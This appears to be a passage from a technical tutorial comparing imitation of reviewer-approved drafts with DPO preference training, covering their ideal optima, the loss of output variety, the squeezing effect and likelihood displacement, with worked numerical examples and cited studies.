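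If reviewers approve nearly everything, imitation changes the model very little because approval rates vary little between outputs. No approval probability exceeds 1, so one round can multiply an output's probability by at most $1/A$, where $A$ is the overall approval rate. That limit is 2.2 at 46% approval but only 1.05 at 95%. Suppose the model writes the same 20/50/30 mix, but reviewers approve 99% of complete replies, 97% of vague ones and 90% of wrong ones. Imitation then changes the mix to 21/51/28 and raises the overall approval rate from 95.3% to 95.4%.

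### Repeated rounds, rejection sampling and best-of-n

The company can put the new model into use, review its drafts and imitate the approved ones again. Each round multiplies by the approval probability once more, so after $t$ rounds the target is

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, a(x,y)^t$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to", with the probabilities rescaled to add up to one. The second round gives 56% complete, 43% vague and 1% wrong replies, with 72% approval. The third gives about 70% complete and 30% vague, with 78% approval. If the company kept going, the model would eventually write only complete replies, and approval would level off at 90%.

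The gate is a rejection sampler in the original sense of the term. Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a textbook chapter, traces the name to computational statistics. When statisticians can't sample directly from a complicated distribution, they draw from a simpler one and use a test to decide which draws to keep. The kept draws follow the simpler distribution multiplied by the probability that the test keeps each draw. At the gate, the language model supplies the draws and the reviewer decides which to keep.

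In fine-tuning, rejection sampling usually relies on a ranking instead. The best-of-$n$ version keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs. Suppose a perfect scorer picks the best of four drafts for the blender message. It picks a complete reply unless all four drafts are vague or wrong, which happens with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. It picks a wrong reply only if all four are wrong, which happens 0.8% of the time. A model that imitated the picks would write about 59% complete, 40% vague and 1% wrong replies, and 73% would be approved, about the same as after two rounds of approving and rejecting. However, this requires a ranking, which ordinary verdicts don't provide.

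Expert iteration is the more general idea of repeatedly producing better outputs than the model usually writes and training the model to imitate them. The original method used search to find the better outputs. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) replaced the search with ordinary sampling and an automatic check of the answers. They derived their procedure from expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical algorithm that alternates between two steps. The first step weights each output by the model's probability of writing it times the output's probability of success, which is the imitation target above.

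Singh and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM 2 models with 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. The models learned more from their own correct solutions than from solutions written by people, but gains diminished after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models were overfitting to a small set of problems. In each round, they fine-tuned the original model instead of the previous round's model. This gave similar results on the trained task and much better ones on related tasks, although in theory the starting model should make no difference, because the training target depends on which model wrote the drafts.

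If the check never makes mistakes, the theory also predicts no benefit from a second round, because every output has an approval probability of 0 or 1, and squaring it changes nothing. Later rounds must therefore help for reasons the formula leaves out. For example, the first round may not fully reach its target, or the improved model may solve problems for which the original never produced a correct answer to imitate.

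### From two verdicts to a preference

Preference training starts from pairs. Suppose the reference model writes two drafts for the same prompt, with approval probabilities $a_1$ and $a_2$, and reviewers judge them independently. They approve the first and reject the second with probability $a_1(1-a_2)$, and do the reverse with probability $a_2(1-a_1)$. If exactly one draft is approved, the chance that it is the first is

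$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{a_1(1-a_2)}{a_1(1-a_2) + a_2(1-a_1)}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $a_1(1-a_2)$ gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{a_2/(1-a_2)}{a_1/(1-a_1)}} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{a_1}{1-a_1} - \log\frac{a_2}{1-a_2}\right)$$

This is the logistic function of the difference in log approval odds. It has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model (Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, 1952), the formula used to train reward models. Here the reward is the log approval odds, $r(x,y) = \log\frac{a(x,y)}{1-a(x,y)}$.

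Complete, vague and wrong replies have approval odds of 9, 1 and 1/9, so their rewards, the natural logs of those odds, are 2.2, 0 and −2.2. When reviewers approve only one reply in a pair, they choose a complete reply over a vague one 90% of the time and over a wrong one 98.8% of the time, or in 81 pairs out of 82.

Researchers usually have to assume that the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences. For pairs made from two independent verdicts, the model follows from how the company builds the pairs. The model can also hold when one reviewer judges both drafts and reviewers differ in strictness. If a strict reviewer's log odds of approving are lower by the same amount for every draft, subtracting one draft's log odds from the other's cancels that amount.

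A single pair doesn't show how much better one output is than the other. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, criticise DPO because its loss uses only the order of the two outputs, even if one is toxic and the other a little clumsy. They propose requiring a larger gap in likelihood between the outputs when separate quality scores differ more. With unlimited data, how often one kind of reply beats another would provide some of this information, since complete replies beat wrong ones more consistently than they beat vague ones. But these frequencies don't measure how serious a fault is. If reviewers reject 99% of replies with a misspelt company name and 99% of replies with dangerous safety advice, both kinds of reply have the same approval odds.

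### From preferences to a trained model

With these rewards, the usual objective of reward minus beta times the KL divergence becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution. The probabilities must add up to one, so the proof adds a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint, differentiates with respect to each output's probability and sets the result to zero:

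$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Beta and lambda are the same for every output, so at the optimum $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ must be the same for every output too. If it were higher for complete replies than for vague ones, shifting a little probability from vague to complete would improve the total. Solving for the model's probabilities gives

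$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Because the reward is the log of the approval odds, the exponential turns it back into the odds:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{a(x,y)}{1-a(x,y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Repeated imitation has the same form, but the reward is the log approval probability and beta is $1/t$, because $a^t = e^{t \log a}$. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar result for image generators. Users of services such as Midjourney see four images and pick one to enlarge, and developers later train new models on the enlarged images. The researchers assumed that people pick each image with probability proportional to $e^r$. If people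 choose from a very large number of images, $t$ rounds of training on their choices have the same effect as RLHF with beta equal to $1/t$, even though the developer never uses the rejected images. With only $K$ images, one round can raise an image's probability by a factor of at most $K$, much as one round of imitation at the gate is limited to a factor of $1/A$.

A developer can reach the optimum from preference pairs by training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning. With enough pairs, the reward model's scores approach the log approval odds plus a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the optimum. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, explain that the developer usually normalises the scores, which makes the scores of below-average drafts negative. Reinforcement learning therefore produces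 a negative gradient for those drafts even when every raw score is positive.

DPO reaches the same optimum without the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the formula for $\pi^*$ to express the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible output. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

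$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the approved output and $y_l$ the rejected one. The first term in the brackets measures how much more likely the approved output has become since training began, in logs and multiplied by beta. The second does the same for the rejected output. These terms are the implicit rewards, written $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$. The loss falls when the approved output gains on the rejected one, whatever happens to their absolute probabilities.

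The gradient shows what one step of training does:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \underbrace{\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)}_{\text{weight}} \Big[\underbrace{\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x)}_{\text{raise the approved output}} - \underbrace{\nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)}_{\text{lower the rejected output}}\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the approved output and lowers that of the rejected one. Imitation would use only the first term in the brackets and lacks the second, the negative gradient. The weight is the probability, according to the model's implicit rewards, that the rejected output is better, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, training could make the model degenerate.

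Suppose a pair has an approved complete reply and a rejected wrong one. At the start, the model is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. If training then raises the share of complete replies from 20% to 40% and cuts the share of wrong ones from 30% to 10%, the ratio of complete to wrong replies becomes six times what it was. With a beta of 1, the weight falls to 0.14 and the pair has little further effect. With a beta of 0.1, the weight is still 0.46, so the pair affects training almost as much as it did at the start.

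When reviewers' verdicts are inconsistent, preference training eventually stops pushing the model further. Among 100 pairs of a complete and a vague reply, reviewers approve the complete one in 90. Suppose the model's implicit rewards also predict a 90% chance that the complete reply is approved. Each of the 90 pairs then has a weight of 0.1 in favour of complete replies, and each of the other 10 has a weight of 0.9 in favour of vague ones. Both groups total 9, so they cancel out. For the prediction to reach 90%, beta times the change in the log ratio of the complete reply's probability to the vague one's must equal 2.2. With beta at 1, the ratio must rise ninefold, and with beta at 0.1, it must rise by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

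### The optimum in terms of the approved and rejected drafts

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, describe the same optimum using only the data. In their notation, $\pi_w$ is the distribution of the approved outputs and $\pi_l$ the distribution of the rejected ones. Their Theorem 4.3 assumes that the two outputs in each pair are independent draws from these distributions. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

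$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

They prove it by differentiating the loss, but counting pairs also works. For any two outputs, pairs with $y_1$ approved and $y_2$ rejected occur in proportion to $\pi_w(y_1)\,\pi_l(y_2)$, and the reverse pairs occur in proportion to $\pi_w(y_2)\,\pi_l(y_1)$. The loss is smallest when the odds the model predicts match the odds in the data:

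$$\left(\frac{\pi(y_1)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)^{\beta} = \frac{\pi_w(y_1)/\pi_l(y_1)}{\pi_w(y_2)/\pi_l(y_2)}$$

The theorem's formula satisfies this for every pair of outputs at once. Independent draws are enough to make the Bradley–Terry model hold, with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward. Pan and colleagues say that their result doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model to hold, which is true only in the sense that they don't assume it separately.

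At the review gate, the reference model writes two drafts and the company keeps the pair if exactly one is approved. The probability of getting a particular approved draft together with a particular rejected one is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\,a(y_w) \times \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\,(1-a(y_l))$. This splits into one factor for each draft, so the theorem's independence condition holds. The approved drafts have the distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, a / A$, as in imitation, and the rejected drafts have the distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}(1-a)/(1-A)$. Their ratio is

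$$\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} = \frac{a(x,y)}{1-a(x,y)} \times \frac{1-A(x)}{A(x)}$$

The reference probabilities cancel, leaving the approval odds times a factor that is the same for every output and so disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. The theorem therefore gives the same optimum as the derivation from Bradley–Terry.

If the company filled the rejected side of each pair with random, unreviewed drafts from the reference model instead of real rejections, $\pi_l$ would equal $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. By the theorem, DPO with a beta of 1 would then reproduce the approved drafts, as Pan and colleagues note, so it would have the same target as one round of imitation. At a beta of 0.1, it would have the same target as ten rounds.

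Pan and colleagues use this special case to argue that DPO can't be expected to produce outputs much better than the approved ones, and in their experiments the quality of the approved outputs mattered far more than that of the rejected ones. With real rejections, though, the ideal optimum beats the average approved draft. For the blender message, the mix of approved drafts has a 63% approval rate, and DPO with a beta of 1 reaches 80%. This gain comes from favouring the best approved drafts over the mediocre ones, so DPO still can't exceed the 90% approval rate of complete replies.

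These results rest on several assumptions:

- The two drafts in a pair answer the same prompt and come independently from the same model. Pairs made from edits break this assumption. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ then favours anything that distinguishes the editor's writing from the model's, including length.
- One verdict doesn't affect the other, apart from a difference in strictness that applies equally to both drafts.
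- There is unlimited data, so every output appears in many pairs. In reality, most long replies appear once. If the company has a single pair, the approved draft has won 100% of the comparisons, and the loss can keep falling as the gap between the drafts widens without limit. An output that appears in no pair at all gives the DPO loss nothing to raise, as Pan and colleagues also show.
- Training runs to completion, and the model can represent the optimum exactly. In practice, developers usually stop early, and one update can change the probabilities of many outputs besides the two in the pair.

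DPO depends less than imitation on the drafts coming from the reference model. Suppose an older model wrote them instead, and 10% were complete, 30% vague and 60% wrong. A model that imitated the approved drafts would write 30% complete, 50% vague and 20% wrong replies. Its approval rate would be 54%, instead of the 63% it would reach with the reference model's drafts, because imitation also copies how often the older model wrote each kind of reply. The older model's probabilities cancel in the DPO optimum, so DPO's target would stay the same, as long as the older model wrote every relevant kind of draft often enough for reviewers to judge it.

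Neither method can give any probability to an output that the reference model never produces, because both formulas multiply by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that DPO's implicit reward is undefined for such outputs and unreliable for very rare ones.

### Both methods on the three drafts

The table shows the ideal result of each method for the blender message.

| Training | Complete | Vague | Wrong | Approval rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
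|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 30% | 46% | 0 |
| Imitation, one round | 39% | 54% | 7% | 63% | 0.21 |
| Imitation, two rounds | 56% | 43% | 1% | 72% | 0.47 |
| DPO, beta = 1 | 77% | 21% | 1% | 80% | 0.82 |
| DPO, beta = 0.1 | Nearly 100% | Less than one in a billion | Practically 0% | 90% | 1.61 |

One round of imitation removes most of the wrong replies but slightly increases the share of vague ones, because a vague reply has a 50% chance of approval, slightly above the average of 46%. DPO with a beta of 1 cuts vague replies by more than half.

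The two methods differ most in how they treat good outputs. The next table shows how much each method raises the probability of a better output relative to a worse one.

| Approval probabilities of the two outputs | Imitation, one round | DPO, beta = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 10 times | 11 times |
| 10% and 50% | 5 times | 9 times |
| 50% and 90% | 1.8 times | 9 times |
| 90% and 99% | 1.1 times | 11 times |

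When comparing two outputs, imitation uses the ratio of their approval probabilities. DPO multiplies this by the inverse ratio of their rejection probabilities. If both outputs are poor, their rejection probabilities are similar and the methods nearly agree. If both are good, their approval probabilities are similar, but the worse output may be rejected ten times as often. DPO uses this difference, so it can still improve a model whose drafts nearly always pass. In the earlier example with 95.3% approval, imitation lowers the rejection rate from 4.7% to 4.6%, while DPO with a beta of 1 lowers it to 2.5%. However, collecting enough pairs would take many reviews.

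No value of beta makes DPO match imitation exactly. Imitation raises the ratio of complete to vague replies 1.8 times, which DPO would match with a beta of 3.7, and the ratio of vague to wrong replies 5 times, which would require a beta of 1.4. Imitation is relatively good at removing bad outputs and relatively weak at favouring very good outputs over good ones. More rounds of imitation strengthen the preference for complete replies over vague ones, but it takes between three and four rounds to match DPO with a beta of 1, and about 37 to match it with a beta of 0.1.

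This difference comes from how each method weights the outputs, not from a limit of supervised fine-tuning itself. In reward-weighted regression, which Tajwar and colleagues group with the methods that have no negative gradient, the developer fine-tunes on the model's outputs and weights each by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the developer knew the approval odds and used their log as the reward, the method would have the same target as DPO. But a single verdict gives a weight of only 1 or 0, and over many verdicts these weights average to the approval probability. To get the odds, the developer must also estimate how often reviewers reject each output.

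Beta has a large effect on these results. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers using DPO or RLHF typically set beta between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the approval odds to a power between 10 and 100. The row with a beta of 1 therefore shows a milder effect, and the last row is closer to the target that developers set. A run that stops early will fall short of that target.

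### What is lost in variety

If the company generated two drafts for the same message, they would initially be of different kinds 62% of the time. The figure is 55% after one round of imitation, 36% after DPO with a beta of 1, and practically zero after DPO with a beta of 0.1. Losing the wrong replies does no harm, and losing the vague ones probably doesn't either. But the same arithmetic applies to differences among good replies, so training can also reduce useful variety.

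Suppose a model uses two wordings of a complete reply equally often, and reviewers approve one 90% of the time and the other 88%. After a round of imitation, the model still uses each about half the time. After DPO with a beta of 0.1, it uses the one approved more often 89% of the time, and with a beta of 0.01 the other almost never appears. If reviewers approved both equally often, the ideal optimum would keep them in their original proportions at any beta, but exact ties are unlikely among thousands of possible wordings.

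Slocum and colleagues work through a similar case in which 80% of people prefer one output and 20% prefer another. If the reference model writes both equally often and beta is 0.1, the optimal model produces the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. This worries them partly because a model that always gave the most popular answer to a question of opinion, such as how best to reduce income inequality, would misrepresent what people think. They also found repetition in fiction. When they asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model they had trained with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, it frequently gave the doctor the same name.

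Variety also matters when a model gets several attempts at a problem. In their example, a difficult geometry problem, 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another, but only the second works. By their formula, with a beta of 0.1 and a reference model that uses both equally, the trained model would try the second technique 1.7% of the time. It would have only a 16% chance of trying that technique at least once in ten attempts. A model that used it in 40% of its attempts would almost always try it within ten.

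Rafailov and colleagues say that the KL penalty preserves variety and stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer, while Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty for the loss of variety. The formulas partly support both views. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* points out that without the penalty, the optimum is to produce the highest-reward output every time. Removing the penalty would therefore reduce variety further. But at the usual values of beta, the penalty is so weak that the optimum is nearly the same as without it.

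Slocum and colleagues are on firmer ground when they object that one setting controls two different things. The KL penalty rewards the model both for writing varied outputs and for writing outputs that the reference model considers likely. They split these into separate terms, with a coefficient $\alpha$ for variety and $\beta$ for closeness to the reference model. In the two-output case, where a share $p$ of people prefer the output, the optimum becomes

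$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, this is ordinary DPO. If $\alpha$ is 1, the model favours each output in proportion to the share of people who prefer it, apart from the influence of the reference model. Their models did best between these extremes, and quality fell when $\alpha$ was too high. They suggest that this is partly because some disagreement in the data is error, and favouring the majority cancels out some of it. Sampling more randomly from a DPO model is a poor substitute, because a setting high enough to vary the stories also produced strings that weren't words.

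Imitation reduces variety more slowly than preference training does, but repeated rounds still reduce it. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model repeatedly trained only on outputs people have picked converges to producing only the highest-reward outputs, in their original proportions relative to one another. They also show that mixing in some original data at each round limits how far the model drifts.

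The methods also differ when a model can't represent the ideal mix exactly. The imitation loss becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something reviewers approved, so the model tends to spread its probability over all the approved outputs. Reinforcement learning and some forms of contrastive training concentrate probability on a subset of the high-reward outputs. Tajwar and colleagues call these behaviours mode-covering and mode-seeking.

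*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this for tasks where every output is either valid or invalid. The ideal model drops the invalid outputs and keeps the valid ones in their original proportions. One round of imitation with perfect reviewers has the same target. The paper predicts that if the model being trained can't represent this ideal, lowering beta will make it concentrate on fewer and fewer valid outputs.

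## What lowering the probability of a rejected output does to a model

The ideal mixes in the previous section are where training would end with unlimited data. Real training consists of many small updates, and those that lower the probability of a rejected output can have surprising effects. Probabilities add up to one, so whatever probability the rejected output loses must go to other outputs, and the rejection doesn't determine which ones gain it or which ones should.

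### One update on three options

Suppose a model chooses among three options with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a reviewer rejects the third. The model computes these probabilities from logits, which are raw scores that can take any value. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, an operation called softmax. An update that lowers the log-probability of option $k$ changes the logits like this:

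$$z_k \to z_k - \eta\,(1-p_k), \qquad z_i \to z_i + \eta\, p_i \;\text{ for every other option } i$$

Here $p_i$ is the current probability of option $i$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The table uses a step size of 1, which is much larger than in real training but makes the effect easy to see.

| Option | Before | Logit change in the first update | After one update | After five updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
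| First | 60% | +0.6 | 71% | 98% |
| Second | 30% | +0.3 | 26% | 2% |
| Third (rejected) | 10% | −0.9 | 3% | 0.002% |

The second option's probability fell, although nobody rejected it. If the first two options had split the probability the third lost in proportion to their own probabilities, they would have risen to about 65% and 32%. The logit changes multiply the three probabilities by 1.82, 1.35 and 0.41, and the softmax then divides them all by the weighted average of these multipliers, 1.54. The second option's probability falls because its multiplier is below the average. The most likely option other than the rejected one always gains, because it has the largest multiplier, which must be above the average.

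The second option loses probability even if the step is very small. With such a step, an option gains only if its probability plus the rejected option's is more than the sum of the squares of all the options' probabilities. Here that sum of squares is 0.46, while the second option's probability plus the rejected option's is only 0.40.

The table below applies the same calculation to the blender message. The first row is the model's starting mix, and each other row shows the result of one rejection.

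| Rejected reply | Complete | Vague | Wrong | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 30% | 46% |
| Wrong | 20% | 68% | 12% | 53% |
| Vague | 26% | 32% | 43% | 43% |
| Complete | 7% | 62% | 31% | 40% |

Rejecting a wrong reply makes vague replies more common but complete ones hardly more so. Rejecting a vague reply lowers the approval rate, because wrong replies were already more likely than complete ones and so gain more probability.

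### The squeezing effect

Lowering the probability of a rejected output moves probability from other options to the most likely one, which Ren and Sutherland (2024) call the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that the rejected option must lose probability and the most likely remaining option must gain it. The effect on the other options depends on the starting distribution. If all options start equally likely, the remaining ones gain equally. If one option dominates, as often happens when a language model picks its next word, all the others lose probability.

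Squeezing is worse when the rejected option was already unlikely. If the three options start at 60%, 39% and 1%, one update that lowers the third gives about 65%, 34% and 0.2%. The first option gains 5.3 points, 4.6 of them from the second, because the rejected option had only 1 point to lose. This is a particular risk when a person or another model wrote the rejected drafts, since the model in training may never have been likely to write them.

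Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained with DPO on fixed sets of preference pairs. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the approved outputs, the rejected outputs, paraphrases of both and unrelated texts fell. But the log-probability of the model's own top choice at each position in the approved output, summed over positions, rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Imitation had raised the log-probability of the approved outputs more slowly, from −130 to −90.

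Choosing the most likely option at each step doesn't necessarily produce a good reply. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration explains why models sometimes get stuck repeating phrases after preference training. It might also be why Misra and colleagues' DPO models repeated themselves until they ran out of space. Longer fine-tuning before DPO made the decline steeper, because the model's predictions were already more concentrated when DPO began.

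DPO partly protects against this because a pair's weight shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. But as the previous section's example showed, at a beta of 0.1 the weight barely falls even after a large improvement. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images as well as text, similarly concludes that the weight often doesn't shrink enough to suppress the negative gradients from rejected outputs that the model can already easily recognise as bad.

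### When the approved output falls too

DPO often lowers the probability of the approved output, even though it also trains the model directly to raise it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers in which DPO tended to reduce the probability of both outputs in a pair. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement, which they define as occurring when training reduces the preference loss but leaves the average log-probability of the approved outputs lower than at the start.

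The loss allows this because it depends only on the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities. Suppose a pair has an approved complete reply and a rejected wrong one. A model that writes complete, vague and wrong replies 40%, 50% and 10% of the time has the same loss on that pair as one that writes them 2%, 97.5% and 0.5% of the time, because both write four complete replies for every wrong one. The two models would have different losses on pairs that include a vague reply, but most long outputs appear in only one pair or none.

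Whether displacement does harm depends on which outputs gain probability. If the probability moves to another wording of the same good reply, it does no harm. Razin and colleagues think this often happens in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), however, cites several papers that found DPO tends to degrade mathematical reasoning, and points out that only a few responses to a mathematical problem are correct. Probability that leaves a correct solution is therefore more likely to move to an incorrect one.

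A reported drop in the probability of approved outputs is sometimes only the partial loss of an earlier gain. In *ACPO* (2026), which also concerns models that read images, the approved output's implicit reward rose early in DPO and then fell to about +2, while the rejected output's fell to −25. Because the approved output's implicit reward was still positive, the output remained more likely than under the reference model, so this isn't displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.

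Their own experiments produced much larger drops in probability in the simplest possible setting. In each prompt, they asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and it replied with a single token. They first fine-tuned each model on the approved answers, then trained it with DPO on one prompt with one pair of answers. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

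| Model | Approved answer | Rejected answer | Probability of the approved answer | Some answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | "yes", and "Yes" after a space |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The change in the first row is large but harmless, because the model still outputs a token that means yes, just a different one. In the other three rows, the approved and rejected answers mean nearly the same thing, and some of the lost probability went to answers with the opposite meaning. For example, training the model to output "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to output "Yes".

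### Why similar pairs are prone to displacement

Nothing like this could happen in the three-option example, because training could adjust each logit separately. If one update raised the first option and lowered the third with equal force, the two effects on the second option's logit would cancel. The first option's logit would rise by 1, the third's would fall by 1, and the first option's probability would rise from 60% to 83%. But a language model computes all its logits from shared parameters, so a change that affects one output also affects others.

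More precisely, the model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and has another such list for every token in its vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of the two lists: multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results. When DPO favours one token over another, it moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the approved token's list minus the rejected token's. Any token's logit then changes in proportion to

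$$\langle W_{\text{token}},\, W_w - W_l \rangle$$

If the approved and rejected tokens have similar lists, subtracting one list from the other cancels most of what they share. The model then moves in the direction of the remaining difference, which may not point toward the approved token.

For example, suppose each list has only two numbers, one for how negative a word is and one for how emphatic it is. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, −1), so the update makes the model less negative and less emphatic. One full step lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the model initially gave the three words probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, it now gives them 71%, 0.5% and 29%. The preference loss has fallen, because "No" was 18 times as likely as "Never" and is now 133 times as likely. But "No" has also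 become less likely, and "Yes" has gained the probability that the other two words lost.

For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derive a measure they call the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the approved output, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. A high score predicts displacement. Roughly, the first term measures how much lowering the rejected output's probability also lowers the approved output's, and the second measures how strongly training on the approved output counteracts this by raising its probability.

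To test the prediction, they ranked pairs from public preference datasets by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the approved outputs lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Earlier research had suggested the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other as a warning sign, but it didn't predict displacement. So two vague replies might cause displacement even if their wording is quite different, and correcting one date in a draft doesn't necessarily create a dangerous pair.

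Pairs from a review gate may get more similar as the model improves. At the start, about 30% of the blender pairs contain two drafts of the same kind that happened to get different verdicts. When the model reaches the ideal mix for DPO with a beta of 1, that share is about 41%.

### Safety training that weakened refusals

Razin and colleagues also found the problem in a more realistic setting. They tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse harmful requests more often, though both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Another model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the better one.

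After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The drop wasn't a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, because none of the pairs marked complying with a harmful request as better than refusing, and the researchers didn't try to keep the models helpful.

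This seems to have happened because the models were already fairly safe. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO trained the model to make one refusal less likely and a very similar one more likely. As in the "No" and "Never" experiment, both could become less likely, while compliant responses became more likely. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the way the reward model ranked refusals is unlikely to be the cause. Training only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two compliant responses, also reduced the refusal rate.

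A company that has a good model and approves or rejects each draft could be in much the same position, because if most drafts are acceptable, many rejected drafts will closely resemble approved ones.

### Updates that don't stop, and rejections that are wrong

The simplest way to use rejections alone is to minimise the log-probability of each rejected output. This loss has no minimum, because the log-probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Wang, Wang and colleagues note in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised 2026) that such training can become unstable and make the model collapse.

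Imitation pushes an approved output's logit up by $1-p$, which shrinks to zero as the output becomes certain. Lowering a rejected output's probability also pushes its logit by $1-p$, but downward, and this push grows as the output becomes rarer. In the three-option example, the push is 0.9 in the first update and almost 1 in the fifth. By then the rejected option has almost no probability left, and further updates mainly take probability from the second option. Methods that train on rejected outputs without approved counterparts therefore need some way to weaken the push. In DPO, the shrinking weight does this.

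A mistaken rejection is especially harmful if the model already favours the output. Suppose the first of the three options is the right answer and a reviewer rejects it by accident. One update changes the probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% to about 44%, 44% and 12%. The right answer loses 16 percentage points, all to worse answers, whereas the third option lost 7 when the reviewer rejected it.

Such mistakes also make up a growing share of rejections as the model improves. In the blender example, reviewers reject 10% of complete replies. At first, complete replies are rare and account for 4% of rejected drafts. At the ideal mix for DPO with a beta of 1, they account for 39%, because the model writes far more complete replies and fewer bad drafts.

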